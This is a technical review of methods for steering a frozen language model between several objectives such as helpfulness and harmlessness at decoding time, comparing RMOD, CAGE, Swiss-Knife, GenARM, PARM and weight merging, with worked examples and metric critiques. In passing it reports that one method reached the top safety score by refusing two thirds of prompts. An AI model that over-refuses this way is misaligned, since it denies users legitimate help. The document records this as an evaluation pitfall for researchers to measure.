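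In the earlier example, the base model gives a blunt response (helpfulness 2, harmlessness 0) with probability 0.8 and a careful one (helpfulness 1, harmlessness 3) with probability 0.2. If the guided model writes the careful response with probability c, average helpfulness is 2 − c and average harmlessness is 3c. Both equal 1.5 at c = 0.5. At beta = 1, weights of 0.40 for helpfulness and 0.60 for harmlessness give c = 0.5, while equal weights give c = 0.40, with average helpfulness of 1.60 and average harmlessness of 1.21.

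The table gives the reward under a user's actual weights, minus the KL penalty:

| Actual weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Steering with equal weights | Max-min steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.14 | 1.28 |

Max-min gives every user the same result. A user who wants an even balance loses almost nothing, but one who mostly wants helpfulness could have gotten 1.71 by stating the weights.

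Max-min compares the levels of different rewards, so the rewards need a common zero point as well as a common scale. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score does not change a weighted sum's choices, but here it lowers c from 0.5 to 0.25. A preference-trained reward has an arbitrary zero, so the developer has to choose one, such as the base model's average score.

### The procedure for each block

RMOD uses the blockwise guidance described earlier, with a value network that has one output per objective. The main tests used 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each. To choose a block, RMOD starts from equal weights, adjusts them by a fixed number of gradient steps towards w*, and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value.

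The equilibrium p is random, so always keeping the highest-scoring block departs from the theory. In the example, the equilibrium weights give the careful response a weighted value of 2.19 and the blunt one 0.81, so the program keeps the careful response whenever it is among the candidates. With 16 candidates, that happens 97% of the time, and average helpfulness is 1.03 instead of 1.5. In longer responses, later blocks may restore the balance. The printed weight update also multiplies each sampled block by its base probability, which the sampling already accounts for, so that probability counts twice.

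Son and colleagues write that weak guidance spreads the weights evenly and strong guidance concentrates them on one objective. In the example, the exact solution does the opposite. When beta is above 2.16, guidance is too weak to raise harmlessness to the level of helpfulness, so harmlessness gets all the weight. At lower betas, the two objectives share the weight. The program starts from equal weights and takes smaller gradient steps as beta grows, so under weak guidance it probably stops while the weights are still close to equal.

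### Worst-case rewards and the cost to the average

The main test used Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on 1,024 prompts from HH-RLHF with beta at 2. The table gives the worst-case reward, meaning the reward on whichever of helpfulness and harmlessness came out lower:

| Candidate blocks | Equal weights | RMOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
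| 16 | 1.12 | 1.27 |

The upper bounds on KL divergence were nearly the same for both rules. A model fine-tuned on both rewards with equal weights reached only 0.78, at a KL divergence of 336. A copy of the base model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses reached 1.00 at a KL divergence of 8.5, and it generates text as fast as the base model.

These scores come from the reward models that supplied the value functions' training targets. With GPT-4o as judge, RMOD's lower score beat the base model's lower score on 59.1% of prompts, against 57.6% for equal weights. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so this lead could be chance. Max-min did less well in a further test, where the base model wrote 16 complete responses and the reward models were used directly to pick one. Picking by the lower of the two rewards won 52.6% of the time, against 58.5% for picking by helpfulness alone. Son and colleagues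 attribute this to over-optimising the harmlessness reward model. Max-min is especially exposed to that problem because it pushes hardest on whichever reward is lowest, even if it is low only because the reward model is wrong.

With exact values, equal-weight steering gives the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, so max-min can at best match it. Son and colleagues plot the averages but do not tabulate them. On UltraFeedback, with five objectives, equal-weight steering made safety worse while improving the other four, and RMOD kept safety higher but did somewhat worse on the others. When the researchers removed safety and kept the other four objectives, which tend to agree, RMOD had the higher average on all four. This could not happen with exact values at the same KL divergence, so errors in the values or differences in KL divergence must have contributed.

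RMOD also kept its lead with up to ten objectives, such as autonomy and compassion, though the worst-case reward fell for both rules as objectives were added.

### Keeping one objective above a floor

Max-min goes on lifting the worst objective after it is good enough. A floor asks for less: maximise r_1 minus the KL penalty, provided that the average of r_2 is at least some level. The solution has the usual form, except that the program finds the weight:

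p(y | x) is proportional to p0(y | x) × exp((r_1(x, y) + m × r_2(x, y)) / beta)

Here m is the smallest nonnegative number for which the text meets the floor. In the blunt and careful example at beta = 1, steering for helpfulness alone gives an average harmlessness of 0.25. A floor of 1 requires m = 0.56, which gives 1.67 for helpfulness and 1.00 for harmlessness, compared with 1.5 each under max-min. Son and colleagues credit Chehade and colleagues with a 2025 method for steering under user-set constraints.

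A floor on the average score still allows bad individual responses. In this example, two thirds of the responses are blunt ones with a harmlessness of 0. If every response has to meet the floor, the program must reject candidates that fall short. Karmakar and colleagues suggest applying a harmfulness threshold before the final choice, because their system sometimes let through mildly harmful text when it should have deflected the request. A value function only predicts the average outcome of an unfinished response, so the developer should also check the finished one.

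### Objectives that bid for tokens

In economics, common agency is a setting where several parties, called principals, each offer payments to one shared agent. Chen and colleagues' method, CAGE, treats the objectives as principals, the base model as the agent, and additions to token scores as the payments.

At each position, the program takes the 50 most likely tokens. Objective j has a weighted score w_j q_j for each token and offers an amount y_j between 0 and that score. If Y is the total of the offers, the next-token probabilities are proportional to p0 × exp(Y / beta). The program sets each objective's offers to maximise

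sum over tokens of p(token) × (w_j q_j(token) − y_j(token))

Each objective's payoff rises when the tokens it favours become more likely and falls as its offers increase. The program finds the best offers for each objective while holding the others' offers fixed, and repeats this until the offers stop changing. At that equilibrium, changing only one objective's offers cannot increase its payoff.

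Setting the derivative to zero shows what the equilibrium offers look like:

y_j(token) = max(0, w_j q_j(token) − k_j)

The cutoff k_j is set so that the average of max(0, k_j − w_j q_j) under the guided probabilities equals beta. The weighted sum would instead use the full score for every token. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely under the base model, A has weighted scores of 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and B has 0 and 3. At beta = 1, the weighted sum gives A a probability of 0.73. At the equilibrium, the helpfulness offer for A is 1.61 and the harmlessness offer for B is 1.28, so A's probability is 0.58.

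The cutoff makes conflicts between objectives less severe, but it also limits how strongly an objective can count against a token, which is a poor property for a safety objective. If the harmlessness model rates one token as bad and another as catastrophic, and both fall below its cutoff, it contributes nothing for either and cannot distinguish them.

In Chen and colleagues' theorem, the equilibrium for J objectives instead maximises the weighted score minus J times the usual KL penalty, minus a further penalty on the largest proportional cut to any token's probability. In the example, this formula leaves A at 0.50, but the offers settle elsewhere. The proof treats one term as a constant, although that term contains the distribution being optimised. Their stability theorem holds only when beta is very large. With 50 tokens and two objectives, beta would have to be about two million times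 the gap between scores and offers, but the experiments used a beta of 0.1.

The experimental gains were large in one task and small in another. Each cell gives HV and then MIP:

| Test | GenARM | PARM | CAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B, two objectives | 110.66 / 0.506 | 102.64 / 0.502 | 261.26 / 0.795 |
| Alpaca-65B, two objectives | 262.23 / 0.722 | 221.96 / 0.657 | 356.32 / 0.828 |
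| Llama-2-7B-Chat, three objectives | 7.17 / 0.684 | not tested | 7.26 / 0.723 |

Chen and colleagues call the first result an HV improvement of more than 200%, but it is 129% above the best baseline, policy mixing, which scored 114.05. PARM scored below GenARM here, while Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues found the reverse. This suggests that the baselines are sensitive to how they are trained. CAGE steered with a beta of 0.1, while GenARM added its scores at the plain weights, equivalent to a beta of 1. Some of CAGE's lead may therefore come from stronger guidance, and a comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much.

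### Comparing candidates in pairs

Swiss-Knife, from Karmakar and colleagues, changes how the program chooses between candidates but still adds the objectives with weights. For each step of a response:

1. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writes seven candidates.
2. Three adapters on a frozen 7B model, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, score each candidate and estimate the uncertainty of each score.
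3. The program rescales each objective's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the seven candidates, then adds them with the user's weights.
4. It pairs the candidates over five rounds, computes the probability that each beats its rival, and updates their ratings as chess federations do.
5. It samples one candidate, using both the ratings and the summed scores.

Six axioms motivate step 4. The order of the candidates must not matter. Adding a constant to every score must not change the ranking, and neither must multiplying all scores and uncertainties by the same number. A candidate's rating must rise with its own score and fall with its rivals' scores. A less certain score must move its rating less. Finally, a rating must be a sum of independent one-on-one results. Karmakar and colleagues argue that these axioms allow only

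R_i = sum over rivals j of g((μ_i − μ_j) / s(σ_i, σ_j))

where μ is a candidate's summed score, σ its uncertainty, g an increasing function with g(−u) = −g(u), and s a rule that merges two uncertainties into one scale.

The last axiom already assumes much of this form. They also concede in the supplement that the proof needs an extra condition, that the two uncertainties act only through one merged scale. Without it, a rule with a linear g, for example, could add a bonus for being less uncertain than the rival and still satisfy all six axioms.

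The uncertainty axiom even rules out the win probability that Swiss-Knife uses. When a candidate leads by three times the merged uncertainty, its win probability is already close to 1, so a small change in its score has little effect on that probability. Doubling the uncertainty makes the effect about 15 times larger, but the axiom requires it to be smaller.

If all the uncertainties are equal, the formula ranks candidates exactly as the summed scores do, so pairwise comparison can change the ranking only through differences in uncertainty. In the researchers' test, shuffling the uncertainties among the candidates worked as well as using the real ones. The evidence for rescaling is stronger. Removing it lowered the combined quality, safety and honesty score from 0.741 to 0.524, because the honesty scores varied only about a sixth as much as the harmlessness scores. But the test compared rescaling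 only with no rescaling, so it does not show that rescaling within every batch works better than using a fixed divisor.

Over 120 prompts at seven weight settings, Swiss-Knife's combined score was 0.797, compared with 0.750 for the frozen 7B model. The small model writes all of Swiss-Knife's text, but the comparison did not include that model writing alone, so it is unclear how much the steering contributed. The contribution may be modest, because at the sampling temperature of 8, a candidate that ranks first on both ratings and scores is chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 14% for a random pick among seven.

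### Choosing a rule

The weighted sum takes the least computation and is the easiest rule to check, so a developer should first ask whether rescaling the scores or calibrating one weight solves the problem.

| What the developer can specify | Suitable rule | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, and scores on a common scale | Weighted sum | One pass of the base model and of each scoring model per token |
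| Weights, but scores on unknown scales | Weighted sum with a fixed divisor for each objective | The same, after one calibration run |
| A minimum average for one objective | Weighted sum with a calibrated m | The same, after a search for m |
| A minimum for every response | Rejecting candidates, then checking the finished text | One base-model pass per token for every candidate written |
| No weights, but a common scale and zero point | RMOD | 16 base-model passes per token in the tests, about 10 times the unguided time and 4.5% more than equal-weight block guidance |
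| Weights, with a limit on each objective's influence | CAGE | The weighted sum's passes, plus a repeated optimisation over 50 tokens at every position |
| Weights, and adapters that change often | Swiss-Knife | Seven drafts scored by three adapters, 2.1 tokens per second against 24.5 unguided |

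## Testing whether the output follows the weights

A user who raises the honesty weight should get more honest text. A system can score well overall and still fail this test. Swiss-Knife, which compares candidates in pairs, had the best combined score of six methods at all seven weight settings that Karmakar and colleagues tried, but its text was least honest when all the weight was on honesty.

### The procedure

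1. Split the prompts into sets for training, tuning and testing. Lin and colleagues used 8,000, 500 and 1,500 examples. The test set needs prompts on which the objectives conflict as well as ordinary ones.
2. Choose the weight settings, for example in steps of 0.1. With three or more objectives, include plenty of settings where every weight is above zero.
3. Generate responses to the same test prompts at every setting, with the same length limit and sampling rule, and repeat with other random seeds.
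4. Do the same for the baselines: the unguided base model, the base model with the weights written into its prompt, and best-of-N, using the weighted reward to choose.
5. Score every response on every objective with a judge that played no part in training.
6. Record the KL divergence from the base model, the length of the responses, and how many are repetitive or are refusals.
7. Plot the average scores and label each point with its weights.
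8. Check that each objective's score rises with its weight.

The weights don't affect the unguided model, so any difference between its scores at different settings is noise. In Karmakar and colleagues' test, its combined score varied by 0.030 across the seven settings, while Swiss-Knife's varied by 0.028.

The prompted baseline shows whether steering is needed. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". On a pair of objectives it had not trained on, its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. The base model was Llama-2 7B, and newer models follow instructions much better, so this baseline is probably harder to beat now.

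Refusals should be counted separately because a system can score well on safety by answering nothing. In Karmakar and colleagues' test, policy mixing had the highest safety score, 0.991 out of 1, but refused two thirds of the prompts.

### Checking the direction of change

For p_w, the exact solution, raising one weight while holding the others and beta fixed can never lower that objective's average reward. Differentiating the average gives

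change in average r_i per unit of w_i = Var(r_i) / beta

where the variance is over responses from p_w. A variance cannot be negative.

The usual sweep keeps the weights summing to 1, so raising one weight lowers another. With two objectives, the rate at which the average r_1 changes with its weight becomes (Var(r_1) − Cov(r_1, r_2)) / beta, which can be negative. Suppose the harmlessness reward is always twice the politeness reward. At a politeness weight of w, the weighted reward is (2 − w) times the politeness reward, so raising w weakens the push towards polite text. The difference in scale causes this even when the steering works correctly.

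A second sweep that changes only one weight is therefore worth running. If an objective's score falls in that sweep by more than the noise, the cause is the scoring model, the token-by-token approximation, or a judge that disagrees with the scoring model.

Spearman's rank correlation between the weight and the score summarises either sweep. It is 1 if the score rises at every step and about 0 if there is no relationship. With 11 settings, it must exceed about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level. Karmakar and colleagues found 0.21 for Swiss-Knife, which was not significant, and −0.01 without rescaling the scores. Safety rose as expected, but only from 0.955 with all the weight on helpfulness to 0.973 with all of it on harmlessness.

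Comparing the two ends of the range prompt by prompt is a more sensitive test. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) uses a paired bootstrap for this. It draws a new sample of prompts from the test set 10,000 times, recomputes the average difference each time, and reports the interval that holds the middle 95% of the results. If that interval includes zero, the test has not detected an effect.

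### What MIP leaves out

Xie and colleagues describe MIP as measuring how consistent the output is with the preference weights, but it also rises when all the scores rise. For example, suppose the weight settings are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A system that scores (3, 3) at all three has an MIP of 3. A system whose scores move from (2, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 2) follows the weights perfectly, but its MIP is only (2 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.67.

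MIP is right that every user is better off with the first system. It just doesn't measure steerability. To separate the two, subtract the inner product of the average weights and the average rewards:

steering part = MIP − (average w_1 × average R_1 + … + average w_k × average R_k)

The steering part equals the sum of the covariances between each weight and its reward. It is 0 for the fixed system and 1.67 − 1 = 0.67 for the moving one. For the hypothetical systems in the earlier comparison of HV and MIP, it is 1 for System A and −1 for System B. Adding a constant to a reward changes MIP but not the steering part, which is useful because a reward's zero point is arbitrary. Both MIP and the steering part are worth reporting, since a system can follow the weights and still earn low rewards.

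Lee and colleagues add two measures of how well a system treats the user it serves worst. One is the lowest weighted reward at any setting, and the other is the gap between the highest and lowest weighted rewards. They warn that the gap can be small because a system ignores the weights. For example, the system that always scores (3, 3) has a gap of zero.

### What hypervolume leaves out

Hypervolume (HV) doesn't measure whether the output follows the weights. Swiss-Knife had the highest HV of the six methods, 0.580 against 0.495 for the unguided model, though changing its weights had little measurable effect.

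The reference point can also decide the winner. Suppose one system always scores (3, 3) and another reaches only (5, 1) and (1, 5):

| Reference point | HV of (3, 3) | HV of (5, 1) and (1, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 6.25 | 4.25 |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| (−1, −1) | 16 | 20 |

A lower reference point gives more credit to extreme results. Lee and colleagues set theirs at the lowest score that any method got on each objective, minus 10% of the range. With this rule, adding one poor baseline lowers the reference point and could reverse the order of two other methods. *APEX* (2026), on image generation, uses the base model's scores for its main results, so a result counts only if it beats the base model on every objective. That would discard most of a front where users give up some helpfulness for more harmlessness. Lin and colleagues don't state their reference point. It seems best to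 fix the reference point before seeing any results and to also report HV for a second one.

HV and MIP also depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every harmlessness score by 10, including the reference point's, multiplies every HV by 10. Methods still rank the same by HV, but HVs from papers with different judges or reference points can't be compared. GenARM's HV on three objectives with Llama-2-7B-Chat is about six times as high in Lin and colleagues' paper as in Chen and colleagues'. Multiplying the harmlessness scores by 10 can change how methods rank by MIP, because harmlessness then counts for ten times as much.

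HV and MIP also ranked methods differently in Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, which compared fine-tuned models. Panacea had the highest MIP of the five methods and the lowest HV.

### Judges that also labelled the training data

If the judge also supplied the training labels, the scoring model learns the judge's mistakes. For example, if the judge overrates long answers, its labels will favour length, the scoring model will steer towards length, and the judge will give the result high scores. Lin and colleagues' three-objective test may have this problem. HH-RLHF has no humour labels, so the reward models that scored the output probably labelled the training pairs as well.

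Scoring responses with a different reward model takes little compute because the responses already exist. Lee and colleagues re-scored every method's responses with reward models that no method had used in training. Their own method stayed ahead. Rewards-in-Context, which fine-tunes a model to hit reward values written in its prompt, had done well under the original reward models but did very poorly under the new ones.

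Tsoi and Dönmez point out that comparing each model with a reference under one judge cancels any constant bias. The comparison doesn't remove a bias that steering can exploit, such as one toward longer replies. It also helps to know what a judge measures. For example, Lee and colleagues say that the classifier they use to score humour in effect rewards brief, casual replies.

### Predicting which objectives need a weight

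Some objectives rarely conflict, and a separate weight for each adds a scoring model to every token while giving users a choice that makes no difference. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether two cheap measurements can identify such objectives before training:

- The conflict rate is the share of response pairs, labelled for both objectives, in which the objectives prefer different responses.
- The score correlation comes from generated text. A reference model writes one response to each of 400 prompts, a judge scores the responses on both objectives, and the researchers compute the correlation between the two sets of scores.

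They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives. Four came from HelpSteer, a dataset scored by people, and three from UltraFeedback, scored by GPT-4. They treated verbosity as two cases, steering once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones. For each case they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B or Alpaca-7B at five or six weight settings with a multi-objective version of DPO, then counted the settings at which both objectives beat the reference model. (The table has eight rows because of the two verbosity cases, and the researchers' own count of seven pairs includes verbosity once.)

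| Paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Settings where both improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 0.07 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 |
| Shorter answers (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0 of 6 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0 of 5 |
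| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0 of 5 |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 of 5 |

The measurements work for HelpSteer but fail for UltraFeedback, where objectives with high correlations never improved together. Tsoi and Dönmez attribute much of the failure to broken text. The UltraFeedback models wrote up to 970 words per answer, compared with 234 for the reference model, and over 95% of the worst models' responses repeated a four-word sequence.

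The researchers then generated the text again with a penalty on repetition. The outputs became about half as long on both datasets. HelpSteer scores hardly changed, while UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. For comparison, the reference model had scored between 0.43 and 0.60. The researchers caution that the new text differed in content as well as in repetition, and that the judge, ArmoRM, had been trained on data that included both datasets.

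Their detailed scores suggest a further revision. In six of the eight cases, the regenerated responses had higher average scores for both objectives at every setting than regenerated responses from the reference model. The exceptions were shorter answers, which the conflict rate had flagged, and truthfulness, which neither measurement had flagged. Some of the gains for honesty are under 0.02 and could be chance. Scores for complexity and longer answers rose along with helpfulness, even though their correlations with it were near zero.

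A conflict rate well above one half looks like a good reason to give an objective its own weight, and a rate near zero looks like a good reason to merge it with another. For rates in between, a developer has to steer at a few weight settings and check whether the output follows them. The evidence for this comes from one high-conflict case, with one random seed per model, and from fine-tuned models instead of a guided frozen one.

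For a frozen model, covariances give a more direct forecast. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for a small step of reinforcement training with a KL penalty. The step has the same form as p_w, with 1 / beta as its size, so under weak guidance

change in average r_i ≈ (w_1 Cov(r_i, r_1) + … + w_k Cov(r_i, r_k)) / beta

with the covariances taken over the base model's responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have variance 1 and a covariance of −0.5. Helpfulness then improves only if its weight is above 1/3. If harmlessness scores are spread five times as widely, the covariance is −2.5 and the threshold rises to 0.71, so equal weights would make the text less helpful than the base model's.

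These covariances depend on the base model. Lu and Jiang trained two small models for accuracy, brevity and clarity on maths problems, using nine ways of combining the rewards. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. With Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum had this effect. A forecast for one base model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

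### Symptoms, causes and checks

Some clustering on a front is normal. Lee and colleagues cite an old result that evenly spaced weights in a weighted sum give very unevenly spaced trade-offs. The method also matters. Lin and colleagues found much more marked clusters and gaps in GenARM's front than in PARM's.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results cluster, with gaps between them | Scores on different scales, so that most of the change happens over a narrow range of weights; objectives that cancel at mixed weights; objectives that hardly conflict | Measure each score's spread across candidates. Add settings where the front jumps. Compare KL at mixed weights with KL at the ends. Compute the conflict rate. |
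| One objective dominates | Its scores vary more; its reward has a strong negative covariance with the others | Rescale the scores with a fixed divisor and repeat the sweep. Compute the covariances on the base model's responses. |
| Repetitive or broken text | Beta too small; unlikely tokens among the candidates; a judge that rewards length | Plot KL, length and repetition against beta. Restrict the candidates. Generate again with a repetition penalty and re-score. |
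| Almost every response is a refusal | Too much guidance towards harmlessness; a judge that counts refusals as safe | Count refusals separately. Test on harmless prompts. |
| No response to a weight | A scoring model that rates all candidates alike; an objective that nearly duplicates another; an effect smaller than the noise; weights that never reach the decoding program | Put all the weight on that objective and lower beta. If the scores still don't move, test the scoring model alone. If they do, look for cancellation at mixed weights. Compare with the unguided model's spread. |
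| A score falls as its weight rises | A correlated objective with a larger scale; a judge that disagrees with the scoring model | Raise that weight with the others held fixed. Score the same responses with the scoring model's own reward. |
| Gains disappear under a new judge | A judge that shares labels or training data with the scoring model | Re-score all methods, including the baselines, with several unrelated judges. |

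## Guiding one frozen model, mixing aligned models or merging their weights

A developer who can fine-tune language models has other ways to let users choose the weight of each objective, and some generate text faster than a guided model does. Most require fine-tuning the main language model itself, which isn't possible when it is too large. The exception, weak-to-strong mixing, fine-tunes only small models.

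### How the alternatives work

Retraining is the simplest approach. The developer chooses a weight for each objective and fine-tunes the base model on the weighted sum of the rewards, usually with PPO. MODPO does the same from preference pairs, using a version of the DPO loss. Training on all the objectives at once avoids the error introduced by combining separately trained models, but every new weight setting needs a new model.

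Rewarded Soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known form of weight merging. The developer fine-tunes one model per objective from the same starting point and averages their parameters with the user's weights:

θ = w_1 θ_1 + … + w_k θ_k

Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD) is a form of policy mixing. It uses the same fine-tuned models but leaves them separate and combines their next-token probabilities. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from the fact that a model fine-tuned for objective i under a KL penalty ideally has p_i proportional to p0 × exp(r_i / beta). Multiplying such models together, each raised to its weight, gives

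p_1^w_1 × … × p_k^w_k ∝ p0^(w_1 + … + w_k) × exp((w_1 r_1 + … + w_k r_k) / beta)

When the weights sum to 1, the right-hand side is p_w. The program doesn't have to run the base model, because each fine-tuned model's probabilities already include the base model's as a factor. At each step it picks the token with the highest product. The identity holds for whole responses, and applying it token by token introduces the normaliser error described earlier.

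Mixing aligned models keeps the beta used to fine-tune them. A developer who wants stronger steering can also run the base model and use p0^(1 − s) × (p_1^w_1 × … × p_k^w_k)^s, which has the same effect as dividing beta by s but adds one more model to every step.

Merging can be seen as an approximation to mixing that takes less computation. If fine-tuning moves the parameters only slightly, the network's outputs change roughly in proportion, and averaging the parameters has about the same effect as averaging the log-probabilities. The approximation breaks down for larger changes. Suppose a network scores a token by multiplying two of its parameters, and fine-tuning sets them to (2, 0) in one model and (0, 2) in another. Both models give the token a score of 0, so mixing does too, but averaging the parameters gives (1, 1) and a score of 1. Shi and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty,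 the best model for a given weighting of the objectives may not be among the merged models.

Weak-to-strong mixing fine-tunes a small model for each objective with DPO and uses these models to steer a large frozen one. It differs from GenARM mainly in the training loss.

The last alternative is to fine-tune one model that takes the objective weights as input. MOODPO puts these weights in the prompt, while Rewards-in-Context uses target reward values. Conditional language policy merges parameters as Rewarded Soups does, but trains the merged models at randomly drawn objective weights, so training covers the mixtures as well as the single-objective endpoints.

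### Cost

The table gives the number of models for k objectives when users can choose among S weight settings. "Large" means the size of the base model. The counts of trained and running models for merging, mixing, GenARM and PARM come from Lin and colleagues.

| Approach | Trained | Stored | Run for each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining for each setting | S large | S large | 1 large |
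| Weight merging | k large | k large | 1 large |
| Policy mixing | k large | k large | k large |
| One conditioned fine-tuned model | 1 large | 1 large | 1 large |
| Weak-to-strong mixing | k small | Base + k small | Base + k small |
| GenARM | k reward models | Base + k reward models | Base + k reward models |
| Value functions, 40 candidates | k small | Base + k small | Base + 40k small evaluations |
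| PARM | 1 reward model | Base + 1 reward model | Base + 1 reward model |

The storage column overstates the differences when developers use LoRA, because the k fine-tuned models can share one copy of the original parameters. Shi and colleagues suggest this to save memory when mixing.

The sizes of the models matter more than the counts. The next table gives the computation per token for three objectives, in units of one pass through a billion parameters. The reward models have seven billion parameters and the value functions have 1.1 billion.

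| Approach | 7B base model | 70B base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging, retraining or one conditioned model | 7 | 70 |
| PARM | 14 | 77 |
| Policy mixing | 21 | 210 |
| GenARM | 28 | 91 |
| Value functions | 139 | 202 |

With a 7B base model, GenARM needs more computation during generation than mixing aligned models, because its reward models are as large as the base model and the base model has to run too. It needs less only when the base model is much larger than the reward models. Most published comparisons use a 7B base.

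Guidance doesn't always reduce training compute either. On Llama-2 13B with two objectives, Carleton and colleagues used just under 17 GPU-hours in total to fine-tune one model per objective with PPO, and about 19.3 on the same machine to collect data and train MAVIS's value functions. Both took far less than retraining for 11 weight settings, which would take around 90 GPU-hours at the same rate per model.

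With merging, the server has to build a different network for each set of objective weights, a practical drawback that the tables leave out. It therefore can't process requests with different objective weights in one batch, whereas it can with mixing, GenARM and value functions.

### Flexibility

Adding an objective requires one more large fine-tuned model for merging or mixing, and one more scoring model for GenARM or value functions. In both cases the existing models stay as they are. A conditioned model, whether a language model or a reward model like PARM, has to be retrained on all the objectives. If a separate model is trained for each weight setting, every setting that gives the new objective some weight needs a new model.

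Merging requires fine-tuned models with the same architecture and starting point, but mixing requires only a shared tokenizer. Mixing can therefore combine models of different sizes that other people trained for other purposes. Shi and colleagues mixed two 13B DPO models with a 7B model fine-tuned on example answers. Together these models covered safety, coding and general preferences. The best combination brought the rate of toxic text on the ToxiGen benchmark close to zero and improved scores on three coding and reasoning tests by 8% to 33%. Gains on new tasks might be smaller, because these figures describe the best of several combinations.

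Giving an objective a negative weight steers text away from it. This works when mixing models, as long as the weights sum to 1, but not when merging models. It also works with guides, as Mudgal and colleagues showed by giving response length a negative weight.

Developers who mix or merge aligned models have to repeat all the fine-tuning when they replace the base model, whereas existing reward and value models often still work if the new base model has the same vocabulary.

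When a model is too large to fine-tune, only guidance and weak-to-strong mixing are possible. Xu and colleagues steered a 65B Alpaca model with their 7B helpfulness and harmlessness models and traced a Pareto front, but they couldn't fine-tune the 65B model for comparison. Lin and colleagues left merging and ordinary mixing out of their 65B test for the same reason. So nobody has measured how far a small guide falls short of fine-tuning at this size with several objectives. The nearest evidence is the single-objective test on Tulu2, where a 7B guide recovered most of the gain from fine-tuning the 70B model with DPO.

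### PARM's safety tests

Lin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of merging, mixing and guidance, on their helpfulness and harmlessness task. For merging and mixing, they fine-tuned one DPO model per objective from Alpaca-7B, with the same LoRA rank, learning rate and number of epochs (one) as GenARM's reward models. They then ran every method on the same test prompts at 11 weight settings, with at most 1,024 tokens per answer and a beta of 1, and scored the answers with two public reward models.

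The 65B test kept the same 7B guides and changed only the base model. Each cell gives HV and then MIP:

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Alpaca-65B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 / 1.40 | not run |
| Policy mixing | 89.96 / 2.15 | not run |
| Weak-to-strong mixing | not run | 96.57 / 2.94 |
| GenARM | 99.34 / 0.80 | 114.76 / 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.38 / 2.59 | 121.73 / 3.46 |

Separate guides produced a better front than mixing, with HV 10% higher on the 7B base and 19% higher on the 65B base, but their output followed the preference weights less closely, with lower MIP on both bases. PARM had the highest HV and MIP. Merging had the lowest HV by a wide margin, though its MIP was higher than GenARM's.

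GenARM's low MIP may come partly from the two objectives' scores being on different scales. This is an inference that Lin and colleagues didn't test. They set beta_r to 0.01 for both objectives and added the scores with the plain weights, whereas Xu and colleagues had used a different beta_r and a different range of coefficients for each objective. If one objective's scores vary much more than the other's, that objective determines most tokens at almost every weight setting, and the results bunch together, as GenARM's did in this test.

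A scale mismatch can't fully explain the gap. The DPO models used for policy mixing had the same training settings as GenARM's reward models and also used the plain weights. A mismatch could therefore have affected them too, yet their MIP was 2.15. Carelessness with the baseline is also unlikely, since GenARM's lead author is one of PARM's authors. Rerunning GenARM with a fixed divisor for each objective would show how much of the gap is due to scale.

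Later reruns by other groups make it uncertain whether GenARM or policy mixing performs better. GenARM's MIP more than doubled when Xie and colleagues reran it, and policy mixing had a slightly higher HV than GenARM in Chen and colleagues' test of CAGE. It seems safest to treat the two as roughly equal on a 7B base until someone compares them with calibrated scales and at the same KL divergence.

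### Tests against merging and retraining

Three other groups compared their own methods with merging and with retraining for each setting. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B with PPO. On summaries, scored for quality and faithfulness, mixing generally gave a better Pareto front than merging or retraining. On dialogues, mixing beat merging for every pair among helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher than merging's when all three were weighted equally. Retraining beat mixing on the pair of harmlessness and humour. MODPO's retrained models were also slightly better than mixing in a test on Alpaca-7B.

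Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with Rewarded Soups and with retraining by PPO, again on Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 compared each method's answers to 500 prompts with the base model's, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When judging helpfulness, GPT-4 was instructed to ignore harm and to prefer a useful answer to a harmful question over a refusal, so the two objectives conflict directly on such prompts. GenARM's front was better than Rewarded Soups' and about level with retraining's. This comparison used GenARM's separately tuned beta_r values and the rescaled harmlessness coefficient, so it is probably a fairer test of GenARM than the one that gave an MIP of 0.80. Xu and colleagues show the fronts only as plots, without HV or MIP.

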